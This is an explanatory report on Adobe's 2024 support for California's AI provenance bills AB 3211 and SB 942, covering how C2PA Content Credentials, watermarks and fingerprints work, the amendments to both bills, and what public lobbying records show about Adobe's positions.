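# Adobe's 2024 lobbying on California's AI provenance bills, AB 3211 and SB 942

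## How does content provenance work, and why did Adobe promote it?

In 2024 the California legislature considered two bills, AB 3211 and SB 942, meant to show people whether AI had made an image, video or recording. SB 942 became law, but AB 3211 died on the Senate floor. The Senate's staff analysis of AB 3211 lists Adobe, the company that makes Photoshop, among the bill's supporters. By then Adobe had spent nearly five years promoting provenance data as its own answer to the same problem. Provenance data is information attached to a file about where it came from and how it has changed.

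By 2024 anyone could make a realistic fake image, voice or video in seconds and for very little money. Chandra (2024) explained in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity* that image generators had moved from GANs, an earlier design of neural network, to diffusion models, which give better and more varied pictures. Parsons (2023), who ran Adobe's authenticity programme, told a US Senate forum on elections in *Written Statement of Andy Parsons* that people had made over 3 billion images with Firefly, Adobe's generator, in eight months. He also cited fakes already in circulation: a video of Ukraine's president ordering his troops to surrender, and a picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that moved markets. He also feared that people who know about fakes would stop believing real pictures.

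### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

Engineers have three main ways to connect a file with facts about its origin. One is metadata, which is data stored alongside the content, such as the date and camera model in a photograph's file. Anyone can edit ordinary metadata, but signed metadata carries a digital signature that becomes invalid if someone alters the record.

A watermark is part of the content itself. It may be visible, like a logo in the corner, or made of tiny changes to pixels or sound that only software can detect. An invisible watermark holds little information, often just an identifying number.

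A fingerprint is a short value that software computes from the content, without adding anything to the file. The software then searches a database for the same value or a similar one. An exact fingerprint stops matching after any change to the file. A "soft" fingerprint still matches after resizing and light edits, but it sometimes matches the wrong picture.

Microsoft researchers compared all three methods in *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026). They concluded that no method is foolproof and that each can mislead people who rely on it alone.

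| Technique | Where the information sits | After an ordinary upload | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file, beside the content | Often lost | Anyone can remove it |
| Invisible watermark | In the pixels or sound | Usually survives | Skilled attackers can remove or forge it |
| Soft fingerprint | In an outside database | Software can compute it again | Near matches can be wrong, and storage is costly |

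### How C2PA works, step by step

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard, also called C2PA, for signed provenance data. Content Credentials is the public name for records that follow the standard. Engineers call a single record a manifest, and C2PA (2025) describes its parts.

1. **Recording.** A camera or editing program writes a list of statements, or assertions, about the file. The standard defines 20 kinds. Every manifest must include a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited".
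2. **Binding.** The program runs the file through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string and gives a different string if the input changes at all. It stores the result in the manifest as a second compulsory assertion.
3. **Signing.** The program bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it with a secret key. A certificate, of the type that web browsers use to recognise a secure site, links that key to a named organisation.
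4. **Checking.** A viewer's software computes the hash again, compares it with the stored one, tests the signature, and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list that C2PA maintains.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) points out that the signature in step 3 normally belongs to the vendor of the software or camera, not to the artist. An artist who wants to vouch for a picture by name needs an extra identity assertion.

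When someone edits a file, the editing program keeps the old manifest and writes a new one that lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". An ingredient may be a parent (the image the editor started from), a component (a clip inside a longer video) or an input (the prompt given to an AI system). Readers can trace the manifests backwards to see as much of the file's history as was recorded.

### One image, from Firefly to a social network

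When a designer generates an image from a prompt in Firefly and downloads it, Adobe automatically attaches a Content Credential. According to Adobe's help page, the credential lists Adobe Inc. as the issuer, along with the date, the application, the AI tool and the action, "Created". It includes the designer's name only if the designer chose to add it. Adobe may also keep a copy of the record in its public cloud.

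The designer then opens the picture in Photoshop, replaces the sky and exports a JPG. The new manifest can list the Firefly image as its parent, so a viewer sees both the AI origin and the later edit. But according to Adobe's export instructions, the user can choose to publish the credentials to Adobe's cloud, attach them to the file, or leave them out.

Next the designer posts the picture on a social network, which shrinks and recompresses it. This changes the bytes, so the old hash no longer matches. In this example the network also discards the manifest, so people who see the post can't see the picture's history. If the designer attached the record only to the file, it can't be recovered from that copy.

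If the designer had published the record to the cloud, a viewer could drop the picture into Adobe's Inspect tool, which tries to find the stored record. An invisible watermark makes this recovery more reliable. It carries an identifier that software reads from the pixels, and a lookup service returns the matching manifest. Without a watermark, a fingerprint can serve as the search key, though C2PA recommends that a person review the match. The recovered manifest describes the original file, not the recompressed copy, so the link between the two is only as reliable as the watermark or fingerprint. C2PA calls a record backed up by a watermark or fingerprint a Durable Content Credential.

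A valid credential proves that the record has not changed since it was signed, that the protected parts of the file still match it, and that the signer holds a certificate from a recognised issuer. It does not prove that the scene is real, because a camera will sign a staged photograph as readily as an honest one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that it also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a C2PA record as evidence "when present and silent when absent", so a missing credential proves nothing either way. This matters for any law meant to catch deceivers, since they have every reason to remove the credential.

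Adding a watermark does not settle every case, because the manifest and the watermark are checked independently. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image can carry a cryptographically valid manifest asserting human authorship and a watermark in its pixels that contradicts that claim.

### Adoption and weaknesses in 2025 and 2026

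Many companies now attach Content Credentials. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Fujifilm had added support to cameras by 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), which harshly criticized the result. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones, for example, attached a record only to pictures with AI edits, so ordinary photographs had none. Google's Pixel 10 brought the standard to a mass-market phone in 2025. OpenAI has attached credentials to generated images since 2024, and its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company would add SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, because metadata is often lost. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026.

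Little of this provenance data reaches the public. The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms. None kept the record or let users see it, and only YouTube indicated the video's origin at all, according to the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made items on five platforms and found correct labels on 169. In a later Indicator test, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Indicator counted labels, not surviving records, so its audits measure the platforms' diligence more than the standard itself. *C2PA content credentials*, from IPTC, the press body that maintains photo metadata standards, gives a more direct figure. In July 2026, IPTC's crawler found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images,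 or 0.22%.

The coalition acknowledges in its own security document that C2PA offers no protection against complete removal of a manifest. The system also has internal faults. Researchers from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026). They found that C2PA failed to meet even its own security goals.

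In their clearest example, a photographer, Adam Horshack, got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. A second approved checker reported it as invalid, and neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. The standard makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy.

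The team also replaced timestamps without being detected. They changed the location in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph without invalidating the signature, because the phone stored the location in a part of the file that the hash does not cover. An image from an Arizona state pilot programme passed its check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

C2PA addresses general concerns about quality through a conformance programme, in which toolmakers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their products comply. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the evidence is largely self-reported and that nobody examines the product or its source code. Version 2.3 of the standard included some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, in April 2026, added no others.

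These are serious defects for a court or a newsroom. They matter less for labelling the output of an honest AI company, where nobody is trying to forge anything and the usual failure is that a platform removes the label. Young and colleagues are more hopeful than the security team. They argue that a manifest signed in a secure environment, with a linked watermark to recover it, can give high-confidence results. Microsoft helped to found C2PA, so theirs is partly an insider's view, though they also expect attackers with a state's resources to defeat all three techniques.

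### Adobe's campaign for provenance

At its annual conference on 4 November 2019, Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) with the New York Times Company and Twitter. The aim was an industry standard for attribution (Adobe, *Introducing the Content Authenticity Initiative*, 2019). A year later, Adobe previewed a tool in Photoshop and on Behance, its portfolio site, that recorded an author's name, location and edit history (Adobe, *The Content Authenticity Initiative unveils content attribution tool within Photoshop and Behance*, 2020).

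In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA to write the standard (C2PA, 2021), while the CAI kept working to persuade others to use it. The CAI had 1,500 members by July 2023, over 3,000 by April 2024 and more than 6,000 by the end of 2025.

Adobe put the standard into its own products early. It launched Firefly in March 2023, and by October 2024 Photoshop, Lightroom and Firefly supported Content Credentials, according to Adobe (2024), which also listed a new free web app for adding them to other work.

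Because adoption was voluntary, a platform could discard the attribution data a creator attached. In July 2023 Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, appeared before a US Senate subcommittee on intellectual property and urged Congress to make platforms keep that data (Rao, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*). He also wanted AI legislation to include provenance requirements "for everyone that makes, uses, and distributes content".

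Four months later Parsons repeated the demand on platforms and also asked Congress to require election campaigns to put Content Credentials on their online material. Adobe had already recommended both measures to the Federal Election Commission, the agency that regulates US campaign finance. Parsons rejected automated deepfake detection as the main remedy, arguing that it makes too many errors and usually comes after millions of people have seen the fake.

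In 2024 Adobe presented its case to a state audience. In *Provenance*, a set of slides from Adobe's policy staff on the website of the National Conference of State Legislatures, Brooke (2024) described Content Credentials as an opt-in "nutrition label" and said that the vast majority of digital content does not necessarily need transparency. This is slightly at odds with Rao's "everyone". It fits better with Parsons's version, in which most creators could still choose not to disclose anything, but platforms could not delete the information they did disclose.

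### Public interest and commercial interest

Adobe's public argument was about trust. Rao (2024) wrote in *Adobe on Fighting To Restore Trust Online* that restoring transparency online had never been more important, with some four billion people expected to vote that year. Parsons wanted people to see who made a picture and what had changed, and to decide for themselves what was true. Adobe did not ask governments to make that judgment. His example was a candidate who uses AI to tidy the background of a photograph that shows her really shaking hands with voters. Unlike a list of edits, a bare "AI" label on that picture would mislead people.

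Adobe also had a commercial interest in provenance. Rao told the senators that Firefly's training on licensed images made it "more attractive" to businesses afraid of copyright claims, and that Content Credentials could help artists show which parts of a work a human had made and so claim copyright in them. In 2025 Adobe launched a paid line around the same technology, Content Authenticity for Enterprise, which its announcement placed inside the company's marketing and Firefly products. TechTarget's *Adobe advances GenStudio AI for video, Firefly, and ad prep* reported that large customers such as Coca-Cola were planning to embed the credentials.

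It is fairly safe to infer that a legal duty to write or keep provenance data would have favoured Adobe. Its main tools already wrote the records, while competitors without them would have had to catch up. Social networks, a business in which Adobe has little beyond Behance, would have borne most of the cost of preserving credentials. Neither Rao nor Parsons gave the Senate any such reason, and some facts point the other way. The standard is open and the code is free, so a rival could comply without paying Adobe, and the rules Adobe asked for would have bound its own image generator. The campaign also began more than three years before Firefly existed. Concern for the reputation of Photoshop, long synonymous with doctored pictures, may explain those early years better than any plan to sell AI, though that is also an inference.

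## What would AB 3211 and SB 942 have required?

Adobe had urged Congress to require provenance data from AI companies and to stop platforms from discarding it. Two Democrats in the California legislature introduced bills on the same problem, Senator Josh Becker with SB 942 on 17 January 2024 and Assembly Member Buffy Wicks with AB 3211 on 16 February. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy organisation, sponsored AB 3211, while SB 942 had no sponsor.

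The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of AB 3211, *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), divided the task of labeling content into three steps. AI companies would label everything their systems make as "fake", camera makers would label recordings as "real", and online platforms would show the labels to the public. AB 3211 covered all three steps, and SB 942 covered only the first. In the committee's analysis of SB 942, *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), staff wrote that Becker wanted the bill to set a "floor" above which companies could innovate. They called AB 3211 "far more prescriptive".

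### The bills side by side

The table compares the last version of AB 3211 (*California Digital Content Provenance Standards*, 2024) with the version of SB 942 (*California AI Transparency Act*, 2024) that the governor signed.

| | AB 3211 (23 August 2024) | SB 942 (signed 19 September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Makers of any size, if the public can use the system and it can produce realistic fakes | Covered providers: makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users |
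| Platforms | Large online platforms, with at least 2 million monthly users in California | No duties |
| Camera and phone makers | Must let users add provenance data to recordings | No duties |
| Content | Images, video and audio | Images, video and audio |
| Mark on AI content | Provenance data that is difficult to remove | A latent disclosure, plus a manifest disclosure if the user wants one |
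| Tool for the public | A tool that reads provenance data, from the company or a third party | A free tool that recognises the company's own output |
| Enforcer | California Department of Technology | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel, through the courts |
| Penalty per violation | Up to $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise up to $25,000 | $5,000, with each day counting as a new violation |
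| Start date | 1 July 2026 | 1 January 2026 (later postponed) |

In SB 942, a latent disclosure is a mark that software can detect but people do not see. A manifest disclosure is a label that a person can easily see or hear. It is unrelated to a C2PA manifest, which is the signed record inside a file.

The two bills' penalties are hard to compare. SB 942's $5,000 penalty applies to each day, so a company that offered a non-compliant generator for a year would owe about $1.8 million. AB 3211 had higher amounts but did not define a single violation, so a company that failed to mark a million images might have faced one penalty in total or one for each image.

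### How AB 3211 changed

AB 3211 began as a placeholder about website privacy policies. Its first real version, dated 21 March, was the strictest and the only one to mention C2PA (successive bill texts in CalMatters, *AB 3211*, 2024). It would have required cameras to offer watermarks compatible with widely used industry standards, "including" C2PA's Content Credentials, and platforms to use the same standards when they read and labelled content.

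The March text also prohibited companies from distributing any tool with "the capacity to remove watermarks" from AI content. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that people can strip watermarks with screenshot tools, file compression software and "image editing programs like Photoshop". Read literally, the March version would have barred Adobe from distributing Photoshop. The April rewrite limited the ban to tools designed to remove watermarks. By August the ban covered only tools whose primary purpose was removing watermarks, and only where the removal was likely to deceive consumers.

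Staff objected to two other March provisions, and Wicks removed both in April:

- One prohibited the release of any AI system whose watermarking other people could disable. Since anyone can alter open-source software, staff concluded that this would effectively ban open-source generators, and expected it to remove Meta's Llama 2 from the market.
- The other made platforms disable the accounts of users who posted deceptive AI content without disclosing it, which raised concerns under the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech.

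The same rewrite removed the reference to C2PA, which never returned. Staff had noted that no single set of watermarking standards existed, and that Wicks partly intended this because she hoped a duty to make a good-faith effort would push companies to develop best practices. That may be why the new text named no standard, though staff did not make that connection in their analysis.

The version of 10 June was still very broad. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) lists its requirements. AI companies would have had to place an invisible and "maximally indelible" watermark in everything their systems produced, meaning one "as difficult to remove as possible" with state-of-the-art techniques. They would also have had to keep a searchable online database with a fingerprint of every realistic item. Chatbots would have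 had to get each user's consent before starting a conversation. Platforms would have had to sort content into categories such as "fully synthetic" and "partially synthetic", find AI content that carried no watermark, and ask users about any upload without provenance data.

The June version covered text, which is much harder to watermark than a picture. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and a short passage leaves little room for one. The Assembly committee's staff had illustrated the problem in April with a watermark that uses the word "banana" ten times. Nobody would notice it in a document of tens of thousands of words, but in a 100-word snippet one word in ten would be "banana".

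This version set penalties of up to $1 million or 5% of a company's annual global revenue, whichever was greater. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff called the penalties "extremely excessive" and calculated that Meta, which had revenue of $134 billion in 2023, could have owed $6.7 billion for a single violation. Wicks agreed to limit penalties to $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent ones. She also agreed to delay the whole bill until 1 July 2026, since some duties would otherwise have begun in February 2025. Both changes entered the text on 24 June.

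On 22 August the Senate replaced almost all the remaining text and changed the title from "Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards" to "Digital Content Provenance Standards". The new version no longer mentioned text or chatbots, and it dropped the fingerprint database and the independent audits. A platform now counted as large at 2 million California users, up from 1 million. Platforms no longer had to look for unmarked AI content or question their users. AI companies still had to test whether people could remove or forge their marks, and send the results to the Department of Technology within 90 days.

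A day later the Senate cut the maximum penalties again, to $25,000 and $100,000. It also added "or disassociate" to the requirement that provenance data be difficult to remove from the content, a small change that bears directly on C2PA.

### Would C2PA metadata have satisfied AB 3211?

Under the March version of AB 3211, cameras and platforms could have used C2PA, which the bill named for both. AI companies would have had to use a maximally indelible watermark. A C2PA record alone would almost certainly not have met that requirement, because an ordinary upload can destroy the record.

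The same was true in June, but the new wording suited a combined system better. Earlier versions required watermarks "containing provenance data", while the June text required only that a watermark communicate the data. It also described a decoder as software that outputs the data "associated with" the watermark. A Durable Content Credential backed by a watermark fits that description well.

By August the bill no longer required a watermark. It defined provenance data as data about the origin or history of content that a company communicates through "widely adopted and relevant industry standards". It listed three acceptable methods: fingerprints, watermarks, and metadata attached to the file, "including through the use of a digital signature". The bill didn't name C2PA, but C2PA produces signed metadata of this kind. Some press coverage missed the change. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft,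 and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*, wrote that companies would have to add watermarks to a file's metadata, which treats two of the three methods as one.

It is less certain that a C2PA record alone would have been enough, because anyone can strip one in seconds, and the words "or disassociate" seem meant to cover that. A company could have argued that lawmakers would not have listed signed metadata as a method if it could never comply, and that the bill measured difficulty of removal partly by "widely accepted industry standards". Adding a watermark or fingerprint would still have been much safer than relying on metadata alone, which would have required a lenient regulator.

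The August text also let AI companies apply provenance data "through the use of third-party technology" and send the public to a third party's checking tool. A small company could have used a supplier such as Adobe for both, which would have made compliance cheaper and given such suppliers a possible market.

### How SB 942 changed

Becker's bill also started as a bare statement of intent. The March version, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024), would have required AI companies to put a visible label on everything their systems generated, including text, and to build a tool that could recognise that content. Companies would also have had to register with the Department of Technology, which could charge them a fee and would publish a list with links to the tools. The Senate dropped the registry in May.

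In June the Assembly rewrote the bill around the two kinds of disclosure. The visible label became optional for the user, but the hidden mark was compulsory. The June version also removed the word "text" but still covered "other digital content", which committee staff warned could be read as including text. An amendment of 19 August excluded text by replacing that phrase with a closed list of images, video, audio and combinations of them.

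The enacted law requires a latent disclosure to convey four facts, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable:

- the name of the company
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

The June draft had a fifth item specifying which parts of the content the AI had made or altered, but lawmakers removed it before the final vote. That item would have helped with the case that worried Adobe's Andy Parsons, a real photograph with an AI-edited background.

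Under SB 942, each company's "AI detection tool" only has to recognise that company's own output. The committee's staff thought this feasible because a company knows what mark it used and can keep a record of everything its system has made. General detectors, which guess from the content alone whether AI made it, are often wrong. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, told the committee that one had judged parts of the US Constitution very likely to be AI-generated. SB 942's tool must report what it finds about the AI system without revealing personal information about the user. Until 23 August the bill required companies to "create" the tool. The enacted law only requires them to make one available, so they can presumably use another firm's.

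The law also covers companies that license their AI system to others. The contract must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add latent disclosures. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Staff considered this a relatively light way to regulate open-source systems, since it relies on contracts and does not require software that nobody can alter.

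C2PA metadata fits SB 942 at least as well as it fits the final AB 3211. The May version of SB 942 explicitly required the file's metadata to identify the content as AI-generated and to give the tool and the date. The June rewrite no longer specified a method and, as staff put it, "very carefully avoids the term 'watermark'". The law's definition of provenance data includes metadata, and a Content Credential can hold all four facts the law requires. The law also calls for consistency with "widely accepted industry standards", and C2PA can reasonably be considered one.

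SB 942 also requires a latent disclosure to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. A company that used only metadata would struggle to argue that nothing stronger was feasible, because invisible watermarks that survive most uploads already exist. The law allows the disclosure to be a link to a permanent web page. Staff noted that a company could repeat such a link many times within one image so that it would survive cropping. A watermark that points to a stored Content Credential would work in much the same way.

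### One AI image under both bills

Suppose a man asks an image generator with 5 million monthly users for a realistic picture of a bridge on fire. He downloads the picture and posts it on a social network with 10 million users in California.

Under SB 942, only the generator's maker has duties. It must put a latent disclosure in the picture, offer the user an optional visible label, and provide a free detection tool. A social network can delete the metadata and show the picture without a label. A suspicious viewer then has to guess which company's generator made the picture and try that company's tool, which may find nothing if the disclosure was only in the metadata.

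Under the August version of AB 3211, the generator's maker would have had to attach data that at least identified the picture as synthetic and named the company. The network would have had to look for that data and show a label that viewers could tap for details. It would also have had to add its own name and the time of posting to the picture's provenance data.

If the man had stripped the data before posting, the network would have had to label the picture as having "unknown provenance". But that label would have appeared on every upload without readable provenance data, including ordinary photographs. Since very few images online carry a C2PA record, most uploads would probably have had the label, and viewers might soon have learned to ignore it.

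AB 3211 also stopped short of what Adobe had asked of Congress, because its final text did not expressly require the network to leave the original record in the file. The network could have read the record, shown the label, and still served a copy without the record. Anyone who saved that copy and posted it elsewhere would have shared a picture with no information about its history, unless it also carried a watermark.

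Neither bill would have required anything of the man himself. The June version of AB 3211 would have required the network to ask him whether AI had made the picture if it could find no provenance data. If he had used a generator with 200,000 monthly users, SB 942 would not have applied, but AB 3211 would have applied in full to the generator's maker. If he had photographed a real fire with a new phone, only AB 3211 would have applied. It would have required the phone's maker to offer him a way to attach provenance data, with his location and other personal details left out by default.

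## What do the records show Adobe did in Sacramento?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee did not list Adobe among AB 3211's supporters for its hearing on 18 June 2024, but Senate staff had listed it as a supporter by 25 August. No comparable record connects Adobe with SB 942. The evidence also lacks Adobe's quarterly lobbying reports, which might explain what happened over the summer.

### AB 3211 from June to August

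The June list had 15 supporters, including the bill's sponsor, CITED. Most were advocacy groups, but the list also included the union SEIU California and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors. None was a technology company. The committee's staff mentioned Adobe in their analysis only as one of the companies behind C2PA, in a passage about the industry's existing voluntary efforts.

The floor analysis appears in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), the bundle of bill summaries for 31 August. Its list of supporters is marked "Verified 8/25/24", two days after the last amendments. It includes all 15 supporters from June and four new ones, Adobe, OpenAI, Digimarc and Steg.AI. All four new supporters already made or used the kind of technology the bill called for. Digimarc and Steg.AI sell watermarking technology, and Adobe and OpenAI were already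 attaching Content Credentials to AI images. The five opponents were the same in both lists.

Adobe therefore registered its support between the June hearing and 25 August. The amendments of 22 and 23 August, which dropped the compulsory watermark, may have won the company over, but the floor analysis gives no dates for individual letters. Wicks had also softened the penalties and delayed the start date in June, so Adobe could have written in July to support the earlier text.

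On 26 August the news site TechCrunch reported that Adobe, OpenAI and Microsoft had written letters supporting AB 3211. The Senate floor analysis also lists Adobe and OpenAI as supporters, but Microsoft's support appears only in the TechCrunch report. CalMatters doesn't list Microsoft in its table of positions on the bill either, although the table includes four advocacy groups that the floor analysis leaves out.

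Microsoft may be missing from the list because its letter arrived after staff checked it, or because the company sent the letter to Wicks without registering a position with the committee. Neither explanation would make TechCrunch wrong. But Microsoft's support is less well documented than Adobe's, and headlines that name the three companies together, such as Jackson's, don't show this difference.

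The floor analysis also leaves out Adobe's reasons. Staff quoted only CITED's argument for the bill, so the analysis does not show whether Adobe liked the whole bill, liked parts of it, or asked for further changes. Lists of supporters and opponents can leave out conditions. On SB 942, for example, Assembly staff described the trade group TechNet as opposed unless the bill was amended, while CalMatters lists TechNet as "Against". Adobe's support could have been conditional too, and only the letter itself would show whether it was.

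### Did Adobe change its mind?

Some reports presented Adobe and Microsoft as former opponents of AB 3211. The claim goes back to an April 2024 letter to lawmakers in which a trade group representing both companies called the bill "unworkable". The description best fits BSA | The Software Alliance, an association of large software companies, but this is an inference from its membership, which includes Adobe and Microsoft. BSA does not appear in either Senate list of opponents or in CalMatters' table.

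Adobe's trade group opposed an early version of AB 3211, but neither Senate list nor CalMatters' table shows Adobe or Microsoft opposing the bill in its own name. A trade group has to take one position for dozens of members, and a member may agree, quietly disagree or have no view. Adobe had good reason to agree, since the March text, read literally, would have stopped it from distributing Photoshop, but the records don't show that it did. Adobe later supported a much narrower version of the bill, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it reversed its position.

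It is harder to tell whether the trade group itself changed its position. BSA is not on the June list of opponents, but it may have dropped its objection by then, or the committee may never have counted its letter as a formal position. It is not among the August supporters either. Two of its members wrote in favour, which suggests that the amendments had met at least some of the group's complaints, but their support is not an endorsement by BSA.

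TechNet, a separate organisation, did not change its position. On 26 August, the day of the TechCrunch report, it told Wicks in a letter, *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), that it and its partners still opposed the bill as amended on 23 August. By late August, Adobe was therefore publicly at odds with a large part of the technology lobby, rather than simply following it in supporting the bill.

### No recorded position on SB 942

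The available records contain no Adobe position on SB 942, for or against.

The lists for SB 942 are short, which makes them easy to check:

| Record | Organisations in support | Organisations opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly privacy committee, 18 June 2024 | PERK Advocacy, Transparency Coalition.ai | Four business groups |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee, for its July hearing | The same two, plus Oakland Privacy | The same four |
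| Senate floor analyses, 28 and 29 August | Transparency Coalition.ai | None |
| CalMatters' table of positions | PERK Advocacy, Transparency Coalition.ai, Oakland Privacy | The same four |

PERK Advocacy is the lobbying arm of Protection of the Educational Rights of Kids, and Transparency Coalition.ai campaigns for rules on AI. The four business groups are TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the California Chamber of Commerce. OpenAI and Microsoft, like Adobe, are absent.

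No single list of supporters and opponents is very reliable. In late August, Senate staff wrote that they had received no opposition to SB 942, but Assembly staff, analysing the same version of the bill, quoted TechNet's objections at length, as well as Oakland Privacy's support. The Senate list evidently omitted several organisations that had taken positions earlier in the year. It could have omitted Adobe too, but it is unlikely that committees in both houses, and then CalMatters, all overlooked a letter from one of the best-known software companies in the state.

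The publicity for SB 942 does not show that Adobe supported the bill. Senator Josh Becker's office announced the June committee vote in *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill* and the signing in *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*. Both releases open by describing the bill as a consumer protection measure, and neither opening credits a company with supporting it.

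Readers could easily mistake SB 942 for the "watermarking bill" that the press reported Adobe supported. The two bills covered the same subject in the same session, C2PA could have helped companies comply with either, and the governor signed SB 942 less than four weeks after those reports.

Adobe may have cared about SB 942 even though it took no position on it. The bill left out the duties on platforms that Adobe had pressed for in Washington, so the company may have seen less in it to support. It may also have worked on the bill privately, as lobbying reports show other companies did without taking a position.

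### What lobbying reports can show

An organisation that employs lobbyists or hires a lobbying firm in California must file a lobbyist employer report, Form 635, every quarter. The organisation reports its total payments to its own lobbyists and to outside firms, along with other spending meant to influence state decisions, and lists the bills and agency matters it worked on. The form does not break down the payments by bill or show whether the organisation supported or opposed anything it listed.

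The filings for July to September 2024 matter most for AB 3211 because that quarter includes the August letters. Those filings were due on 31 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024). Google spent the most that quarter, $10.7 million, its highest quarterly total ever in the state. The article mentions Google's fight against AB 886, which would have made platforms pay news outlets, but the $10.7 million covers everything Google lobbied on.

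Adobe's own reports for 2024 are missing. Without them, we can't reliably say how much Adobe spent on lobbying, which lobbyists worked for it that year, or whether it hired an outside firm. We also can't confirm from the remaining records that Adobe reported work on AB 3211 or SB 942. A letter of support doesn't establish any of this, because a company can send one without employing a lobbyist.

Other companies' filings give a good idea of what Adobe's would and would not show. California Target Book's *SB 892* (2024), a page from a political data service, collects lobbying reports that mention SB 892, a separate bill about how the state buys automated decision systems. Many of the filers worked on AI bills generally, so their reports often also list AB 3211 and SB 942. For example, Microsoft's report for July to September lists 15 bills, including both provenance bills.

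That entry strengthens the case that Microsoft was active on AB 3211 when TechCrunch saw its letter, but it does not show that Microsoft supported the bill, because it lists bills only by number. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which opposed both bills, listed them the same way that quarter. TechEquity Collaborative, whose sister organisation TechEquity Action supported AB 3211, also listed that bill only by number.

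The payments are also hard to assign to particular bills. In the first quarter of 2024, Meta paid the firm Fernandez Jensen Kimmelshue Government Affairs $48,000 for work on 24 bills, including AB 3211 and SB 942. An even split would be $2,000 a bill, but nothing in the filing suggests that the firm divided its time evenly, and it may have spent most of the quarter on one bill. Any estimate of a company's spending on AB 3211 that relies on a filing like this is a guess.

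Lists of supporters and opponents can omit companies that lobbied on a bill. Meta named both provenance bills in its own lobbying reports for the first two quarters of 2024, yet it appears in neither of CalMatters' tables of positions. Amazon's lobbying firm, Pinnacle Advocacy, reported work on SB 942 between April and June, but Amazon has no recorded position on that bill either. Large companies regularly lobby on bills without publicly stating what they want. If Adobe's reports turned out to name SB 942, they would show that the company lobbied on the bill, but not that it supported it.

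The table sets out what each of the three companies' records establish.

| | Adobe | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Senate's June list for AB 3211 | No | No | No |
| On the Senate's August list for AB 3211 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Letter for AB 3211 reported by TechCrunch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded position on SB 942 | None | None | None |
| Lobbying report naming the bills | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, both bills, July to September 2024 |

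Adobe does not appear among the employers whose reports California Target Book collects on that page. Its absence is very weak evidence about AB 3211, because a company that ignored SB 892 would be missing even if it had lobbied hard on provenance. OpenAI and Digimarc, both registered supporters of AB 3211, are missing too.

The lists of bills also contain errors. Workday, a business software company, listed AB 3211 under "SB" instead of "AB", so a search for "AB 3211" would miss its report. TechEquity Collaborative listed AB 3211 among its activities for January to March 2025, months after the bill had died. The entry looks like a copy of the one from the previous summer. A bill number in a filing is therefore decent evidence that an organisation took an interest in the bill at some point, but weaker evidence of when.

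### Adobe's people in California

Two smaller records show that Adobe had staff or lobbyists for California policy around this time, though neither connects them to the provenance bills. On 11 July 2024, between the Judiciary hearing and the August amendments, Adobe advertised for a government relations manager in San Francisco or San Jose. In the advertisement, *Manager Government Relations* (2024), it asked applicants whether they wanted to "drive the future of technology policy in California". Anyone hired would have had little time to influence AB 3211, which died seven weeks later. The advertisement is better evidence that Adobe expected more work in Sacramento than that it was already doing much there.

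The other record, CalMatters' company profile *Adobe Systems, Inc*, shows a lobbyist, Angela Manetti, testifying for Adobe before a judiciary committee on 6 May 2025 about a different bill, AB 446. It shows no testimony for Adobe in 2024. That might suggest Adobe backed AB 3211 in writing but never sent anyone to speak for it, which would be consistent with Adobe's absence from the June list.

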